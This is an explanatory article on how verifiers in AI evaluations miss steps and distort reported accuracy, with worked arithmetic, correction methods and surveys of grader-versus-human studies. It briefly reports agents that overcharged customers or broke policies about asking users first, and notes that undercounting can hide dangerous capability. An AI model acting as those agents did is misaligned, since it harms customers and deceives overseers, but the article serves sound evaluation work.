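# Verifier Bugs in AI Safety Evaluations: Missed Steps and Their Effect on Reported Accuracy

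## What a verifier is and how it can miss a step

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI system can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen, or whether it follows its operators' rules. AI companies, government institutes and independent groups run them, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. One evaluation can produce thousands of outputs, more than experts have time to read, so evaluators often use software, called a *verifier*, to decide whether each output passes. The verifier may be a short program, a language model with written grading instructions (an *LLM grader*), or both.

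A verifier that overlooks a step returns a lower count without crashing or printing a warning. The lower count produces a lower score, which goes into the results with the others. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, warns that bugs can affect results without showing up in aggregate statistics.

### From output to score

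An evaluation starts with a *task*, which consists of an instruction to the model and a criterion for success. The model's response is the *output*, which is text for a chatbot but can be a record of thousands of actions for an *agent*, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. Many safety tasks concern a *protocol*, an ordered procedure whose steps must all be present, such as a laboratory method or the policy that an airline's customer-service agent must follow. A *required step* is an item the verifier must find before the output earns credit.

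The verifier extracts possible steps from each output and matches them against the required steps. Evaluations commonly aggregate these matches into one of two headline figures. A *strict score* is the share of outputs in which the verifier found every required step. A *partial score* is the share of required steps it found in each output, averaged across outputs.

The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) used both in an early method for testing scientific assistance, described in *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, 2024). One task asks for instructions to engineer a petunia that resists a pesticide. Experts write a rubric with levels from 0 to 10, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. An LLM grader checks the levels from lowest to highest and stops at the first unmet requirement. A score below 5 means the protocol would not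 work as written. The grader also scores the same requirements as a flat list, with one to four points for each. It does all this ten times per output, and the evaluators report the median.

Because of the stopping rule, the effect of a grading error depends heavily on where it occurs. If the grader overlooks a level-3 requirement in a perfect protocol, the protocol gets 2 out of 10, while on the flat list it loses at most four points. Ten repetitions reduce the effect of random errors, but not of an error the grader makes every time.

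Some verifiers check only the final result and ignore the steps. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic generally recommends grading the outcome, because agents find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee, and a check for an exact sequence of actions penalizes them for it. Grading the outcome is not always enough for safety questions, however. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that two runs can end in the same state even though one of them broke a security policy on the way. An evaluation of how an agent reached its result therefore has to check the steps.

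Verifiers also differ in how they check an output. A code-based verifier searches for text patterns, runs unit tests or compares database entries. It is fast, cheap and reproducible, but Anthropic lists its main weakness as brittleness to valid variations that don't match the expected pattern. An LLM grader handles free text better, but it can give different verdicts on the same output and needs calibration against human experts. It can also be too generous. Pencharz and colleagues found that theirs occasionally credited information missing from the output.

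### An invented example

Suppose a test requires a model to write a protocol with 12 steps, and the model writes all of them correctly, each on its own line, labeled "Step 1:" to "Step 12:". The verifier finds steps with the search pattern (a *regular expression*, or regex) `Step [1-9]:`, where the brackets stand for exactly one digit from 1 to 9. The pattern matches "Step 7:" but not "Step 10:", which has a second digit where the pattern requires a colon. The verifier misses steps 11 and 12 for the same reason, so it counts only nine steps.

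The program reports no error because no operation failed. A pattern search returns a list of whatever it finds, and a list of nine items is as valid as a list of twelve or an empty one. The program then divides 9 by 12 and stores a partial score of 0.75, or a failure if scoring is strict. An *under-count* is the difference between the number of steps present and the number counted, which is three here. A casual test would also miss the bug, since the program counts correctly for every protocol of nine steps or fewer.

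A count of nine steps out of twelve looks like a language model's mistake. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest to 20% on the longest, and the written work often had steps missing. In part of their analysis, they count markers of the form "Step k" and label an output "under-execution" when the count is too low. There is no sign that their pattern has the invented bug. They state that the measure reflects only visible markers, and they check the intermediate values separately. But a model that did two operations under one marker would get the same label as a model that skipped one. Someone who sees a low count may therefore assume the model skipped a step and not check the verifier.

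*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents revive old software, reports 28 defects in its verifiers, 24 of which denied credit for correct work. In all but one case, the developers initially attributed the discrepancy to the model.

### Where content gets lost

The invented verifier fails at **extraction**. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) measured how many correct answers this kind of failure can miss. They ran a data-analysis agent on 153 questions with numerical answers, read every transcript in full, and found that the agent had answered 72 correctly. A verifier that took the last number in the output as the answer accepted only 19 of those 72. Using a parser that first located the passage most closely related to the question raised this to 62, and adding an LLM grader that read the full output raised it to 70. None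 of these verifiers accepted any of the 81 wrong answers.

Each correct answer that a verifier failed to find is a *false negative*. A *false positive* is the opposite error, a report of something that is absent. *Sensitivity*, the share of present items that the verifier finds, was 26%, 86% and 97% for the three set-ups. Changing the parser alone raised it from 26% to 86%. *Specificity*, the share of absent items that the verifier correctly reports as absent, was 100% throughout. One weakness is that a single annotator labelled the answers and could see the automated grades, though numerical answers left little room for interpretation.

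Extraction also fails more often for some models than for others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, regex parsing failed on 47.4% of outputs from the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and 1.3% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3. Some of those outputs may have contained no answer, but a ranking that relies on such a parser still partly measures how models format their answers.

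Content that has been extracted can still be missed during **matching**. Zheng and Hsu mention a benchmark whose default scorer treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different answers, and Anthropic describes a grader that penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Words are harder to match than numbers, since "spin the tubes" and "centrifuge the samples" can be the same instruction but share only the word "the". An LLM grader will usually recognise such equivalents, but it is still limited by its rubric. Pencharz and colleagues note that a solution gets a low score if it uses a valid approach the experts left out of the rubric.

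A verifier can also miss steps because of **truncated input**. Agent transcripts can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and an evaluator may pass only part of one to the verifier. If steps 10 to 12 are cut off, even a perfect verifier counts only nine. In the closest measurement, which involved a human reader, Zheng and Hsu compared judgements from excerpts of at most 100 characters with judgements from full transcripts. The two agreed in 136 of 153 cases. Some of the disagreements arose because the excerpt contained placeholder text from the interface instead of the answer.

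Sometimes the verifier never runs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines a customer-service benchmark that grades a conversation only after it has formally ended. One general-purpose agent often closed its conversations in a way that did not trigger this ending, so the verifier ran on 51% of its attempts, a share called the *graded fraction*. The software recorded the remaining attempts as zeros, so the score alone does not show whether a zero came from a failed task or a skipped grade.

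A verdict can also be lost after the verifier reaches it. The grading instructions in *DUET* (2026), a system of paired solver and grader agents, describe a run that the LLM grader called excellent. The surrounding software could not parse the verdict and recorded a middling default score instead, which is arguably harder to notice than a zero.

The remaining gap is **a required step that nobody wrote into the check**. It has the opposite effect from the losses above, because outputs that skip the step pass. One task in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* was meant to show that a model could write a numerical solver. The three strongest models did write one, but the task never required it, and the developers concluded that the scores were not evidence of that skill. *Veritas* (2026), which includes an audit of official benchmark verifiers, documents a similar gap in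 a genetics task. The verifier computed precision over the true genes only, so a model could report any number of wrong genes without lowering its score.

### Bugs, wrong answer keys and disputed judgements

A wrong score can also come from a defect outside the verifier. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts benchmark defects by whether they are in the reference solution, the evaluation script, the instruction or the computing environment. In one of its examples, a task asked for a list of drugs as SMILES strings, a text notation for molecular structure, but the evaluation script searched the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet". A correct list therefore fails, and the mismatch is clear from reading the instruction and the script together.

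A verifier may compare answers correctly and still misgrade them because its answer key is wrong. In a bioinformatics benchmark that Tu and colleagues also examined, the reference program counted a gene called FAM138A as protein-coding, which it is not. Testing the verifier's code would not reveal this error, so finding it takes someone who knows genes.

Verifier bugs are harder to identify when the correct judgement is disputed. The petunia rubric required a solution to name its vector, the DNA molecule that carries the new gene into the plant, but the LLM grader tended to accept a generic vector. Human experts, applying the rubric strictly, downgraded more than 70% of the sampled solutions that the grader had rated feasible. The grader was wrong by the rubric, but Pencharz and colleagues then asked whether naming the vector makes success any more likely, and suggested dropping the requirement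 if the experts agreed that it was unnecessary. A generic vector would then no longer count as a fault, even though the grader's code hadn't changed. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a task, and where they don't, it makes little sense to speak of a verifier bug.

After fixing a verifier bug or an answer key, evaluators can *regrade* the stored outputs, which means scoring them again without running the model. If the instruction misled the model, the stored outputs are already affected, so evaluators have to *rerun* the model and score the new outputs.

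### Which way the error points

The direction of the error caused by an under-count depends on what the verifier was meant to detect. An under-count makes a model look worse in an ordinary benchmark but can make it look better in a safety test. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains this reversal by comparing GPT-5 with the much older GPT-2. GPT-5 may count as less safe because it is more coherent and knows more, which lets it produce harmful material that GPT-2 could not.

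**Missed steps in a dangerous-capability test make a model look less capable, and so safer.** Suppose the invented protocol described how to produce a toxin. A score of nine steps out of twelve would suggest that the model had given its user an incomplete procedure, when in fact it had written out every step. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observe in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, that AI companies cite such tests to support claims about risk. Kirgis and colleagues list a real case from HCAST, a set of tasks for AI agents, in which a scoring bug understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Underestimating capability is probably the most worrying direction of error, because people have little reason to recheck a reassuring result.

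**When the verifier in a compliance test misses a precaution, the model looks less safe than it is.** Anthropic describes a test in which a support agent must verify a customer's identity before paying a refund. If the verifier recognises the identity check under only one tool name, it records an agent that used another valid tool as having skipped the check. False alarms also make a model look less safe. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) audited a robot-safety benchmark with a *null agent*, which takes no actions, in this case a robot that never moved. In one group of tasks, the verifier compared objects with a reference position about 7 cm too high, and it reported a fallen object in all 1,950 trials.

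**Missed violations make a model look safer.** When a verifier looks for violations, a false negative is a violation it misses. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, and web agents that broke written policies about asking the user first. A pass-or-fail check on the final result can miss such violations, and Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or only on binary rates like this. Some benchmarks search for keywords, so they miss harmful answers that use other words.

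Jiang's robot benchmark also had this fault. Its verifier checked for fallen objects only when the robot had completed its task, so it recorded no violation if a robot knocked something over and then ran out of time. The verifier's false alarms also counted only on completed tasks, so robots that succeeded more often looked more dangerous.

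## How missed steps change the reported accuracy

The size of the error depends on three numbers: the share of outputs that truly deserve to pass, the verifier's sensitivity and its specificity. Call the true share θ (theta). Good outputs make up θ of the total, and the verifier passes a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Bad outputs make up the remaining 1 − θ, and it wrongly passes a fraction equal to 1 − specificity. The score is the sum of the two:

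**observed pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)**

Epidemiologists use this formula for imperfect medical tests, where θ is the share of people who have a disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM graders. In the paper's example, a grader has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, so the reported score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. This happens because a weak model produces more bad outputs that the grader can wrongly pass, while a strong model produces more good outputs that it can wrongly fail. The errors also shrink the gaps between models' scores. Each point of true accuracy adds only (sensitivity + specificity − 1) points to the reported score, which is 0.6 for this grader, so a true gap of ten points is reported as six.

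The worked examples below assume no false positives, so the observed pass rate equals sensitivity × θ. This assumption is nearly right for many code-based verifiers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran three popular rule-based verifiers on answers to maths problems. Over 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but on average the verifiers accepted only 86% of the correct answers.

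LLM graders vary more in the direction of their errors. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked a grader that decides whether a chat assistant's reply uses the right facts from a group's history. The grader never credited a fact that most human annotators found missing, but it overlooked a third of the facts they found, typically when the reply had paraphrased them. *OSReward* (2026) reports that models judging computer-use agents had the opposite tendency and wrongly accepted failures three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes.

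### Strict scores fall much faster than partial scores

Let *s* be the per-step sensitivity. If misses are independent, the chance that the verifier finds all *k* steps, as strict scoring requires, is *s*ᵏ. A partial score loses only 1/*k* for each miss, so on average it falls to *s* times its true value, however long the protocol is. The table gives the share of perfect outputs that would pass under strict scoring.

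| Per-step sensitivity | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 40% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 4% |

Some current benchmarks have rubrics this long. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests agents on questions about workplace spreadsheets, with 3 to 30 criteria per task and about 11 on average. It ranks models by the share of attempts that meet every criterion. A grader that randomly marked 3% of met criteria as unmet would pass 91% of perfect answers to a task with three criteria and 40% of perfect answers to a task with thirty.

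A per-step sensitivity of 97% may be too high. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no checks with human labels. The best grader reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on transcripts of coding agents. Human annotators did about as well against the final labels. If a grader's sensitivity were 89.4%, only about a third of perfect ten-step outputs would pass. The graders tested date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may be better.

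The table also implies that scores fall as procedures get longer, even when the model does equally well at every length. On a chart, the drop would look like a model losing track of long procedures.

The same arithmetic applies to other rules that require unanimity. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) derives an exponential decline for a rule that keeps a rubric item only if all graders agree about it on every output. Three graders who each err 5% of the time would agree on all of ten outputs only about 21% of the time.

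False positives do less damage under strict scoring, except when outputs are nearly complete. An output that lacks three steps passes only if the verifier wrongly credits all three. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-element checklists. The model accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones. At these rates, an answer missing one element has about a one in ten chance of a perfect score, and an answer missing three has about a one in a thousand chance.

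Zhu's data also show that independence is a simplification, since 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the grader's 85 errors. Clustering changes the strict score even if the average sensitivity stays the same. For perfect ten-step outputs and a per-step sensitivity of 97%, 97% of outputs pass if all the misses fall in the same few outputs, and 70% pass if no output has more than one miss. Independent misses give 74%, so *s*ᵏ is close to the worst case. Clustered misses lower the strict score less, but they can fall mostly on one kind of task or on one model.

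### How a better model can end up behind

Suppose model A truly passes 70% of ten-step tasks, and the verifier finds 97% of its steps. Since 0.97¹⁰ is about 0.737, the verifier reports 0.70 × 0.737, or 51.6%. Model B truly passes only 60%, but it writes in a format that the verifier parses without error, so its score is 60%. B leads by more than eight points, although A is ten points better. B scores higher whenever the verifier finds fewer than about 98.5% of A's steps, so missing one step in sixty is enough to reverse the ranking.

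If the verifier also missed 3% of model B's steps, B would score 44.2% and A would stay ahead. Misses that affect all models equally tend to preserve rankings. The grader that Hu and colleagues studied gave average scores 0.13 lower than human judgements did, but the three systems compared kept their order.

Misses often differ between models. *ABCD* (2026) reports that the standard search pattern for parsing MMLU-Pro answers worked on more than 95% of outputs from most models but on only 70–80% from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics puzzles, better answer parsing raised Claude Opus from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0, and left the scores of cleanly formatted runs unchanged. A clean run with a score of 70 would have ranked above Claude Opus before the fix and below it afterwards.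 *BERT-as-a-Judge* found that Gemma-3 models lost many points even with near-perfect formatting, because their wordy answers failed the text match.

Verifier errors can lower reported accuracy more for stronger models. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, which solved harder problems whose answers the rules often misjudged. Audits described in later sections found reversed rankings in published results.

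### Random misses and systematic bugs

The verifier in the example of models A and B misses steps at random, so it may overlook a step in one output and find the same step in the next. A bug like the single-digit pattern is systematic because it misses step 10 every time. Suppose 30% of the tasks in a test have ten or more steps, and a model actually passes 80% of tasks at every length. A verifier with the single-digit bug marks every long task as failed, so it reports 0.7 × 80%, or 56%. A verifier that failed a random 30% of good outputs would also report 56%, so the score alone can't show which problem the test has.

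Neither problem goes away with more samples. A confidence interval shows how much the score might change if evaluators drew new outputs and graded them with the same verifier. Grading more outputs narrows the interval around the observed rate, even if that rate is wrong. For model A, a typical 95% interval would run from about 32% to 71% with 25 outputs, which just includes the true rate of 70%. With 10,000 outputs, it would run from about 51% to 53%. In simulations with 1,000 graded outputs, Lee and colleagues found that intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at the few values where the two kinds of error cancel.

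Missed steps can change reported accuracy by far more than sampling error. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment that used three extraction rules to score the same 1,319 answers to school maths problems. The accuracies were 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. At that sample size, the usual margin of error is less than three percentage points.

Repeated attempts can help to tell random misses from systematic ones. Evaluators often run a model several times on each task and report the share of tasks it passes at least once and the share it passes every time, as *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on medical records, does. Take the model with a true rate of 80% again, and assume that it succeeds on the same tasks each time. After five attempts:

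- With random misses, it passes 79.8% of tasks at least once, which is almost the true rate, but only 13.4% every time.
- With the systematic bug, both figures stay at 56%.

Random misses therefore make a steady model look erratic, while the systematic bug makes it look consistently unable to do long tasks. *CliniCARE-Bench* also measures how often all attempts get the same verdict, right or wrong, which helps spot repeated errors. But a model can also repeat its own errors, so someone still has to read the outputs.

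Grading the same output several times can offset an LLM grader's random misses. Taking the majority verdict from three independent gradings of each step raises a sensitivity of 97% to 99.7%, and model A's score from 51.6% to 68.2%. But real gradings are rarely independent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models repeated verdicts from one verifier as sharing the same blind spots on a given output, which repetition cannot remove. Peng and colleagues found that majority voting improved accuracy, but with diminishing returns.

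### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows the verifier's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out the derivation:

**corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

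For model A, this is (0.516 + 1 − 1) / (0.737 + 1 − 1), which gives back the true 70%.

In practice, evaluators can only estimate the sensitivity. Suppose someone reads outputs until they have found 100 that truly pass, and the verifier passed 74 of them. The 95% interval for the sensitivity is then about 65% to 83%. Dividing 51.6% by each end gives a true rate between 62% and 79%. Only outputs that truly pass count toward the sensitivity estimate. A random 100 of model A's outputs would include only about 70 of these, so the range for the true rate would widen to about 61% to 81%.

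The graded test is a sample too. Write *p* for the observed rate, θ for the corrected rate, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, *n* for the number of graded outputs, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of hand-read outputs that truly pass and truly fail. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

**[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²**

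With 1,000 graded outputs and 100 good hand-read ones, about four fifths of the variance for model A comes from the hand-read sample. Reading more outputs by hand would therefore reduce that variance much more than grading more would.

The formula makes the corrected rate look more certain than it is when the hand-read sample contains no errors of one kind. If the verifier correctly fails 30 out of 30 bad outputs, its false positive rate could still be nearly 10%, and at 10% the corrected rate for model A would be 65%. Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to each count from the hand-read sample, so that a perfect record doesn't count as certainty. Another option is to recalculate the correction many times with resampled data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this 10,000 times for an LLM that judged whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar.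 The LLM had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the verifier makes errors at the same rates in the hand-read sample and in the test. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of good outputs differs between the two. The verifier's sensitivity must be the same in both, but it often depends on the model, the task or the format.

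If the evaluator measures sensitivity on model A's outputs and uses it to correct both models' scores, A's score becomes 70% and B's becomes 81%. Pooling the two models' outputs gives a sensitivity of about 87% and corrected scores of 59% for A and 69% for B. A shared correction can't fix a reversed ranking because it rescales every score in the same way, which widens the gap in the wrong direction.

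Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real outputs. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The grader's sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for guessing, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting each model separately removed the false confidence but widened the interval, which then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

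Another method, prediction-powered inference, did better. It starts from the accuracy in the hand-read sample and adjusts for how the grader's verdicts differ between that sample and the full test. It put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. It takes more work because it needs hand-read outputs from every model, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when the hand-read sample and the test differ in true accuracy.

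The correction can similarly fail when the mix of tasks changes. The single-digit pattern has a sensitivity of 70% when 30% of tasks are long. If 60% of the tasks in a new test are long, sensitivity falls to 40%, so a true accuracy of 80% is reported as 32%, and dividing by 0.7 raises it only to 46%. If the hand-read sample contains only short tasks, the verifier looks perfect and the correction changes nothing. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* likewise argues for measuring a verifier on the tested model's own errors, because artificial errors may be easier to catch.

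The sensitivity also has to refer to the same unit as the score. Dividing model A's strict score by the per-step sensitivity of 97% gives 53%, far from the true 70%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM graders for customer transactions, acknowledges this kind of mismatch in its own illustration, which combines a sensitivity for problem types with a failure rate for single conversation turns. It also describes a batch in which the grader reported no failures. Dividing zero by any sensitivity still gives zero, so only human reading can show how many failures there were.

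Rates of rare events are hard to correct even when the count isn't zero. Edwards and colleagues give an example from an HIV survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, because false positives could explain much of the original figure. The correction formula sometimes returns an impossible value, which at least reveals a problem. For example, an observed rate of 80% and a sensitivity of 74% would imply that 108% of outputs were good.

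### Modelling the grader's errors

When errors depend on several factors at once, a regression can estimate them together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, propose Bayesian generalised linear models for this. In simplified form, the score depends on an underlying quantity

**φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model + β₃ × grader × model**

where "grader" is +1 for the LLM and −1 for a human, and "model" distinguishes two tested models in the same way. If β₁ is negative, the LLM is stricter than the human overall. If β₃ differs from zero, it is stricter with one model than with the other, which is the difference that a shared correction ignores. A similar term for individual tasks can reveal a bug that affects only long protocols. The Bayesian fit gives a range of plausible values for each effect, so a small sample doesn't produce a falsely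 exact answer. The demonstrations use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover such effects, not how large the effects are in real tests.

The method also needs human grades for some outputs, and reliability statistics calculated without them are a poor substitute. Zhu calculated KR-20, a common measure of how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the LLM grader's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors. In simulations, the same error rate produced KR-20 values from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

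### Pass marks and safety verdicts

When a pass mark is used, a small scoring error can reverse the result, especially if the score is close to the mark. Suppose an output needs eight of ten steps to pass, and the verifier has a per-step sensitivity of 97%. The verifier then passes 99.7% of perfect outputs, compared with 74% if all ten steps were required. But it passes only 78% of outputs with exactly eight steps, which should also pass. In Zhu's experiment, where the answers contained five or six elements on average, the grader was wrong about 4.7% of individual elements. With pass marks of four to seven elements, it was wrong about 4% to 10% of pass-or-fail decisions.

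Some pass marks are stricter than they look. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a test of web-coding agents, sets its mark at 80% of the criteria, but 86.6% of its core tasks have so few criteria that a run must meet every one to pass. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, the pass rate falls from 53.86% to 31.72% when the mark rises from 75% to 85%, and to 7.38% at 95%. Many runs evidently score close to the mark. A verifier that took ten points off every run would lower the pass rate about as much as raising the mark by ten points.

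Safety grades often depend on whether a system's overall violation rate is below a threshold. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives its top grade to systems that produce violating responses at most 0.1% of the time. A system with a true rate of 0.15% would earn that grade if the verifier caught only 60% of violations, since the observed rate would be 0.09%. A system with no violations would miss the grade if the verifier wrongly flagged 0.2% of its responses. The next grade down requires a violation rate at most half that of a reference system. This comparison is less sensitive to missed violations, because their effect cancels out if the verifier misses the same share for both systems.

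Dangerous-capability tests use thresholds too. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on them while designing the test, which stops anyone from changing them after seeing the results but doesn't protect against a wrong score. Suppose a developer decides in advance to add safeguards if a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous protocols. Model A truly completes 70%, but the verifier reports 51.6%, and with 10,000 outputs the interval is so narrow that it seems to rule out 60%. The developer would therefore not add the safeguards. Reading 100 good outputs by hand would correct the interval to 62% to 79%, which is entirely above the threshold, and the developer would add them.

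## Studies comparing automatic step counts with human reading

The error rates in the correction formula come from comparing the verifier's verdicts with what people find when they read the same outputs. Panda and colleagues made this comparison for a step counter in their arithmetic study. Other studies have made it for LLM graders that look for required items in laboratory protocols, maths solutions and image analyses.

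### Step markers and computed steps

In each task of the arithmetic study, the model receives two numbers and a list of steps such as "Step 3: S5 = S4 / S2", and must show the value after every step. A program counts the "Step k" markers in the response and labels it exact if the count matches the number of steps in the procedure, under-executed if the count is lower, and over-executed if it is higher.

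To check these labels, Panda and colleagues counted the steps actually computed in ten random outputs from each of the 15 models. The label matched their count in 132 of the 150 outputs (88%). It was too high in 14 outputs, where the model had copied out the procedure, including the markers, but calculated only some of the values. It was too low in the other four (2.7%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 7%), where the model had calculated steps without writing markers. These four outputs came from four different models, and ten outputs per model are too few to show whether any of these models often omits markers.

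Panda and colleagues ran a second program on all 727,545 stored outputs. It ignored the markers and searched for the value of each variable, whether the model had written it in an equation, a table or a sentence. Of the 281,892 outputs labelled under-executed, 6.7% contained a value for every step, so the marker count had misclassified about 18,900 complete outputs as incomplete. For Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, the share was 28.2%. The value search is itself an automatic verifier, and if it missed any values, the true shares would be higher.

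Mistakes in the other direction were more common. Among the 433,818 outputs labelled exact, 17.7% lacked at least one value. If the value search is correct, the marker count has a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 77% for complete outputs. It labels 61% of outputs complete, but only 53% contain every value. An evaluator who knew only these averages would conclude that the marker count overstates how many outputs are complete, and would have no reason to suspect that more than a quarter of the Nemotron outputs labelled incomplete were complete.

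The two programs' results differ because one looks for markers, which show how the model laid out its answer, and the other looks for values, which show that it produced a result for each step. That result may be wrong, and only 36.9% of the outputs labelled exact had every step correct. Both programs miss any work that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest accuracy of the 15 models, at 60%, but it wrote intermediate values in only 15.5% of its outputs. It often gave the answer straight away, so a low step count for this model is weak evidence that it skipped steps.

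The prompt may have contributed to this, because it includes instructions to show all intermediate steps and to output only the tagged answer. A model that followed the second instruction would get a step count of zero. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions are ambiguous.

The study's main finding does not depend on the markers. For the ten models that usually showed their work, the study checked each written value against the operation that should have produced it. On average, 89% of the steps came before the first error in five-step procedures, compared with 28% in 95-step procedures. The decline with length is therefore real, even though the step counter mislabels some outputs.

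### Protocol graders and experts

Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, used an LLM grader built by RAND, an American research organisation, to score instructions that 11 models had written for common laboratory techniques. They reported that the grader "reaches parity with human experts", but called the finding preliminary and said it needed a more rigorous study. They also named the order of steps and the clarity of the rubrics as problems still to solve. If a rubric lists what an answer should contain, steps in the wrong order can still get full marks.

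A follow-up paper, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), describes the scoring in more detail. The test has 48 questions, each with one response and a rubric of 1 to 22 items. A response earns one point for each rubric item it contains, with no partial points. Three biologists with doctorates graded every response, and the average of their scores is the reference score.

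Dev and colleagues compared several ways of giving a grader the rubric, including putting all of it in a single prompt and asking about each item separately, then adding up the answers. They measured the mean absolute error, the average gap between the grader's score and the experts', as a percentage of the scale. GPT-4.1 had an error of 12.0% with the whole rubric and 14.4% item by item. Three smaller models did better item by item, and the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. The study used only 48 responses, so most of the differences are within the margin of error. Current models may grade better than these.

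Three research assistants who had taken at most introductory biology courses graded the same responses, with an average error of 18.7%. GPT-4.1 was 5.3 points more accurate in a simple comparison, but after adjusting for differences between individual graders, its advantage was 1.5 points and no longer statistically significant. GPT-4.1 therefore did at least about as well as non-experts, which is a lower standard than matching experts.

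An absolute error of 12% doesn't indicate whether a grader missed items, credited items that were absent, or both. If it did both in the same response, the errors can cancel, leaving a measured error of zero. Dev and colleagues chart the direction of the errors separately in an appendix. All 48 responses came from Mistral-7B, a small model released in 2023, so the study can't establish how well the grader would find steps in the longer protocols that current models write.

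The result also applies only to a particular prompt. Dev and colleagues tested the same graders on HarmBench, a set of model responses to harmful requests. GPT-4.1 had an error of 9.8% with the original rubric. The error rose to 43.6% with a rubric that a language model had rewritten to make it clearer, and to 46.9% with a prompt from an automatic optimiser.

With the optimiser's prompts, four different models had an error of exactly 18.8% on a set of 70 agent runs, and their comparisons with the baseline grader had identical standard errors. Dev and colleagues suggest that the optimiser fitted its prompts too closely to artificial examples. But four models that read the runs independently would be unlikely to make exactly the same errors. The models may have given every run the same score, or the software may have recorded a default score when it could not read their replies. Someone would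 have to look at the individual grades to find out.

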